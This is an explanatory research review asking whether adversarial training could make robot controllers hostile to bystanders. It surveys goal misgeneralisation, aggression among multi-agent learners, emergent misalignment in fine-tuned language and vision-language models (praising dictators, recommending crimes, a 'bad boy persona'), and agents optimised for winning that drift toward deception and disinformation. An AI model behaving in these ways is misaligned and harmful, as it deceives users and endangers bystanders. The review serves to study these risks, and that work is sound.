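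The same checks apply to a demonstration in which a humanoid spars with a person. Even if the robot is fully autonomous, its punches may be copied from a boxer's, and it may throw them because training rewarded it with 50 points per hit. The demonstration could show that the robot can perceive a person and aim at them. Testing whether it would aim at a person outside the ring would require giving it a different task with the person still present.

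## Whether learned hostility carries over to other situations

No published experiment appears to have given a fighting robot a different task and observed what it did to a person nearby, or to have trained a controller against disturbing forces and then measured how it treats a bystander. In one of the closest robot studies, a humanoid wrestler kept its balance in wind, but it was alone in the ring. In another, Duan and colleagues had participants pull objects from a simulated robot's grip. They list the virtual setting and the use of only one human adversary per robot among the study's limitations.

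An agent has an aggressive disposition only if it stays hostile where hostility no longer earns reward. The evidence on whether training can produce such a disposition comes from simple game-playing agents, whose networks resemble a robot's motor controller, and from language models, whose networks are very different.

### Habits that outlast their reward

A small network can easily keep a learned behaviour after it stops earning reward. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent earns reward by reaching a coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the far right ignores the coin when it is placed randomly in testing. Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in training, so training did not favour fetching the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

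In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a learner has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode, and it learns to follow another agent that knows the order. When the experimenters replace that agent with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the learner follows it too, despite the penalties.

A robot trained in contests could fail in the same way. In every training bout, the other body belongs to an opponent, so toppling the other body and winning the bout earn the same reward. The wrestlers' inputs, as Gleave and colleagues list them, don't mark the other body as an opponent. If a bystander stood exactly as an opponent would, and all the other inputs were the same, the network would do the same calculation and respond in the same way. Nobody has measured how long the attack would continue once the bystander backed away or the ring disappeared.

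This is the best argument that a small motor policy could carry hostility into a new situation, and it doesn't require the policy to have anything like an attitude. But it applies only to robots that trained against visible opponents, because a controller that trained only against forces has never had another body to knock over.

Training can remove such a habit if it lowers the reward enough. Suppose a walker loses 300 points whenever it leaves its lane to knock someone down, and bystanders appear in 1 per cent of episodes. The habit lowers the average return by only 3 points out of about 3,000, a difference that random variation in training can easily hide. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a wrong goal can persist through training that nearly maximises the average return, but not through training that nearly minimises the worst-case regret (the shortfall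 from the best achievable return). An adversary rewarded for increasing regret would keep putting a bystander beside the lane until the walker stopped attacking. In the paper's grid-world experiments, domain randomisation produced policies with wrong goals. Regret-based methods were more resistant to this problem, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

An adversary that can decide who stands beside the track could make a robot less likely to attack bystanders. The adversary in the 2017 paper can't do that because it chooses only forces.

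Agents can also become aggressive by training among aggressors. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes agents that claim territory on a grid and can zap one another out of the game. Some had an incentive to zap as destructively as possible, and the agents that trained alongside them became fairly aggressive too, even without that incentive. The researchers then used these agents to test unfamiliar ones, which had to be ready for an attack at any time.

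Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that being attacked teaches an agent to attack. However, removing a neighbour also frees its territory, so the attacks may have benefited the attacker all along, and the description doesn't include a count of them. A similar doubt applies to the apple gatherers that Leibo and colleagues studied. When players trained with scarce apples met players trained with plentiful ones, the aggressive players got more reward whichever kind they met, so their aggression was still benefiting them.

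*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which describes a later version of the territory study's test suite, suggests measuring how much the strangers' rewards fall when the trained agents join them. The same measure would also work for a robot and a bystander, since it would detect harm that doesn't involve hitting, such as blocking the bystander's way.

### Bad code and broad malice

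Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, provide the main evidence that harmful behaviour can spread far beyond the task that taught it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

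According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Betley and colleagues also ran a control that presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the code alone could not explain it. The apparent intentions of whoever wrote the code seemed to matter more.

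Betley and colleagues' model copied written examples, whereas a robot controller learns from rewards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) came closer to the robot's case by training another OpenAI model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning. An automatic grader gave higher rewards for insecure code or for wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in many of these cases, especially the version without safety training. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

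Wang and colleagues point out that a reward, being a single number, carries far less information than a written answer. They suggest that it can produce such a broad change because the model already represents a malicious character, which training only has to activate. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they interpret as a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

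Two later studies support this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. Strengthening a single pattern raised misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents for text associated with the patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Nadaf located a related structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so misaligned answers may have fallen partly because the model learned less.

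### A model that sees

Robot developers are starting to build on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested whether the effects of harmful fine-tuning spread to other questions in one such model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma3-4B. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racially stereotyped answers, then asked it 150 general text questions and 250 questions about ordinary photographs. A judging model scored each answer from 0 for harmless to 100 for severely misaligned, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question.

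The average score was 70.71 on questions with photographs, compared with 1.37 for the original model, and 41.19 on text questions. The scores measure severity, not the percentage of harmful answers, and they are higher because only the worst of three answers counts. The photographs also made the test more like the training. Some of the model's bad answers were again stereotypes, so part of the effect may be the trained habit carrying over to new pictures.

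When only a tenth of the training examples were harmful, the score with photographs was 39.12. Gulati and Raval report the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, in which all the examples were harmful but fine-tuning could change fewer parameters, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

The study measured answers to questions and never connected the model to a robot. It shows that the kind of model a robot might use can pick up a broad tendency from narrow training. Any claim that harmful answers would lead to harmful movements is an inference.

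### How fragile the effect is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had almost no effect.

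Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Answer length had apparently produced much of what looked like a change in the model's values. They also found that the changes inside the network that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment did not reliably coincide with misaligned answers.

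This criticism weakens the claims about recovery more than the evidence for the original effect, which also appeared in their experiments. Nadaf's results raise a more central problem. When he fine-tuned models on Betley and colleagues' data, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the security-course version. If implied intent were the main cause, the second group should have given fewer misaligned answers. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the direction of the first training update, but it was small and didn't show in the finished models' answers. His model is probably much smaller than GPT-4o, which may explain the result, but the control does not seem to work equally well in every setting.

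### Competition and cooperation

Insecure code is harmful in itself, whereas an adversary in robot training mainly creates competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter language models to compete for a simulated audience by writing sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people compared two messages, and El and Zou trained the model on the message most of them preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

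El and Zou then checked the messages for five kinds of harm, such as false claims about a product. Harm increased in 9 of 10 cases, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. With the second method, disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. The exception was the other model's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Most of the increases were large relative to the starting rates, but those rates were low, so the great majority of sales pitches still contained no detected falsehood.

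This is good evidence that rewarding a model only for winning can teach it harmful methods that nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence that those methods carry over to other situations, because El and Zou tested each model on new products, candidates and stories within the task it had trained on, where a false claim could still win customers. *Evolving Deception* (2026) goes further. Language-model agents optimised only for victory drifted towards deception, and their deceptive strategies also worked in new competitive settings, though deception still helped them to win there.

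Cooperation can carry over as well. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on the Red-Black Game, in which two teams repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. A larger model wrote the training examples, which were arguments for cooperation, and the researchers removed any that relied on retaliation.

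The model was then tested, without further training, in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and have to trade for what they lack. Every agent was initially prompted to exploit others. With the trained model, 91.5 per cent of encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6 per cent for the untrained model. The survival rate was 85 per cent with the trained model and 13 per cent with the untrained one.

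The result shows that a disposition learned in one game can carry over to another, even against contrary instructions, and that it need not be hostile. However, agents in Sugarscape survive by trading, so cooperation was still in their interest. The disposition also seems to depend on language. In the Red-Black Game, one trained agent among four untrained teammates raised cooperation from about 25 to 62 per cent, but only to 38 per cent when it could announce its vote but not give reasons.

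### What a motor policy has to work with

The walker's controller in the 2017 experiments has about 5,700 adjustable weights, while the model that Nadaf studied has 14 billion. Small size alone doesn't prevent aggression, since Leibo and colleagues' apple gatherers learned to disable rivals with two layers of only 32 units. But the gatherers could see their rivals, and they learned when to fire a beam. They had no opinions on other subjects, such as dictators, that this training could change.

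Emergent misalignment seems to work by activating something a language model learned earlier from text written by people. A motor policy that starts from random weights has never been trained on stories about villains. None of its inputs represents a person or an intention, so it has no basis for a general attitude towards people.

The argument can be made more exact for a controller that trains against bodiless forces and receives information about other people only later. Let s be the robot's own state and y the new inputs that describe a person. The first layer of the enlarged network computes

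$$h=\sigma\left(Ws+Vy+b\right)$$

where W and V are tables of weights, b is a set of constants and σ is a simple non-linear function. Disturbance training set W and b, but V did not exist at the time. If the designer starts V at zero, the robot moves in exactly the same way whoever is standing nearby. If V starts with random values, the robot may react oddly to people, but the adversary didn't teach it those reactions. Any systematic response to people has to come from later training.

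A robot's learned resistance to being moved does carry over to other situations. For example, a humanoid arm was twice as hard to move after training with pushes, although that training involved no learned adversary. This resistance could hurt a person even if the controller had learned no hostility.

Research on self-driving cars suggests that adversarial training can also make a policy timid. In this research, the adversary makes other vehicles drive dangerously. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that, without constraints, this can make the policy drive too cautiously. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) warns that a policy trained too heavily on rare dangers can fail in normal conditions. Neither warning is about aggression, but both papers mention these failures to justify their own methods and don't measure how the cars treat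 other drivers.

### Separate layers, or one network

A robot can use a large pretrained model without putting it in charge of balance. In the usual arrangement, the large model receives camera images and instructions and chooses a goal, such as a walking speed or a place to put a hand. A much smaller motor policy then turns the goal into joint commands many times a second. Written as equations,

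$$c=\pi_\theta(\text{images, instruction}),\qquad a=\mu_\phi(s,c)$$

where c is the goal, a is the set of joint commands, and θ and φ are the weights of the two networks. During disturbance training, the program typically picks goals at random from a fixed range and adjusts only φ. The large model isn't running, so θ stays as it was. If the large model had no tendency to send the robot after a bystander before the training, it has none afterwards. This follows from the set-up and doesn't need an experiment.

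The two layers can still affect each other later on. Suppose a developer goes on to train the upper model by reinforcement learning, and another robot blocks the path. Clearing the path is worth 200 points, and a fall costs 1,500. If a shove makes the robot itself fall one time in five, shoving brings an average of

$$0.8\times 200-0.2\times 1500=-140$$

points, and training discourages it. If disturbance training has cut the risk to one in twenty, the average becomes 190 − 75 = 115 points, and training favours the shove. The adversary has taught the robot nothing about other agents, but a sturdier body has made pushing them worthwhile. This is an inference from how rewards work, and no experiment appears to have tested it. In practice, it may be the likeliest way for disturbance training to contribute to aggression, because it needs no carry-over of hostility at all.

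The separation disappears if a single pretrained network both interprets the scene and commands the joints. Training it to withstand an adversary would then adjust weights that may also help to represent people and intentions. For the language-model results to apply to such a robot, several things would have to be true:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Narrow harmful training changes a large model's behaviour on unrelated questions | Measured, but the size of the effect varies with the model, the questions and the data |
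| Rewards alone can cause the change | Measured by Wang and colleagues on two versions of o3-mini |
| The change also occurs in models that take in images | Measured by Gulati and Raval on one small model |
| Learning to withstand an adversary has the same effect as learning to give harmful answers | Inferred, with no direct evidence |
| A model that gives harmful answers also makes a robot act harmfully | Inferred |

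The fourth step is the weakest. When an adversary pushes the robot, training rewards the robot for stepping quickly or bending a knee, and neither implies that it is malicious. If implied intent is what matters, this training is closer to the security-course control than to the insecure code. A single network that learned to box would be more worrying, because training would reward it for hitting a human-shaped body. It might still represent boxing as a sport with rules, but relying on that is risky because Nadaf failed to reproduce the control's effect in his models' answers.

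If such a network did become hostile, a short course of harmless training might not undo the hostility. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, but Gulati and Raval used similar training on their vision-language model and could only reduce its misalignment, not remove it completely. Rao and colleagues saw a rapid improvement, but it largely disappeared once the answers were the same length.
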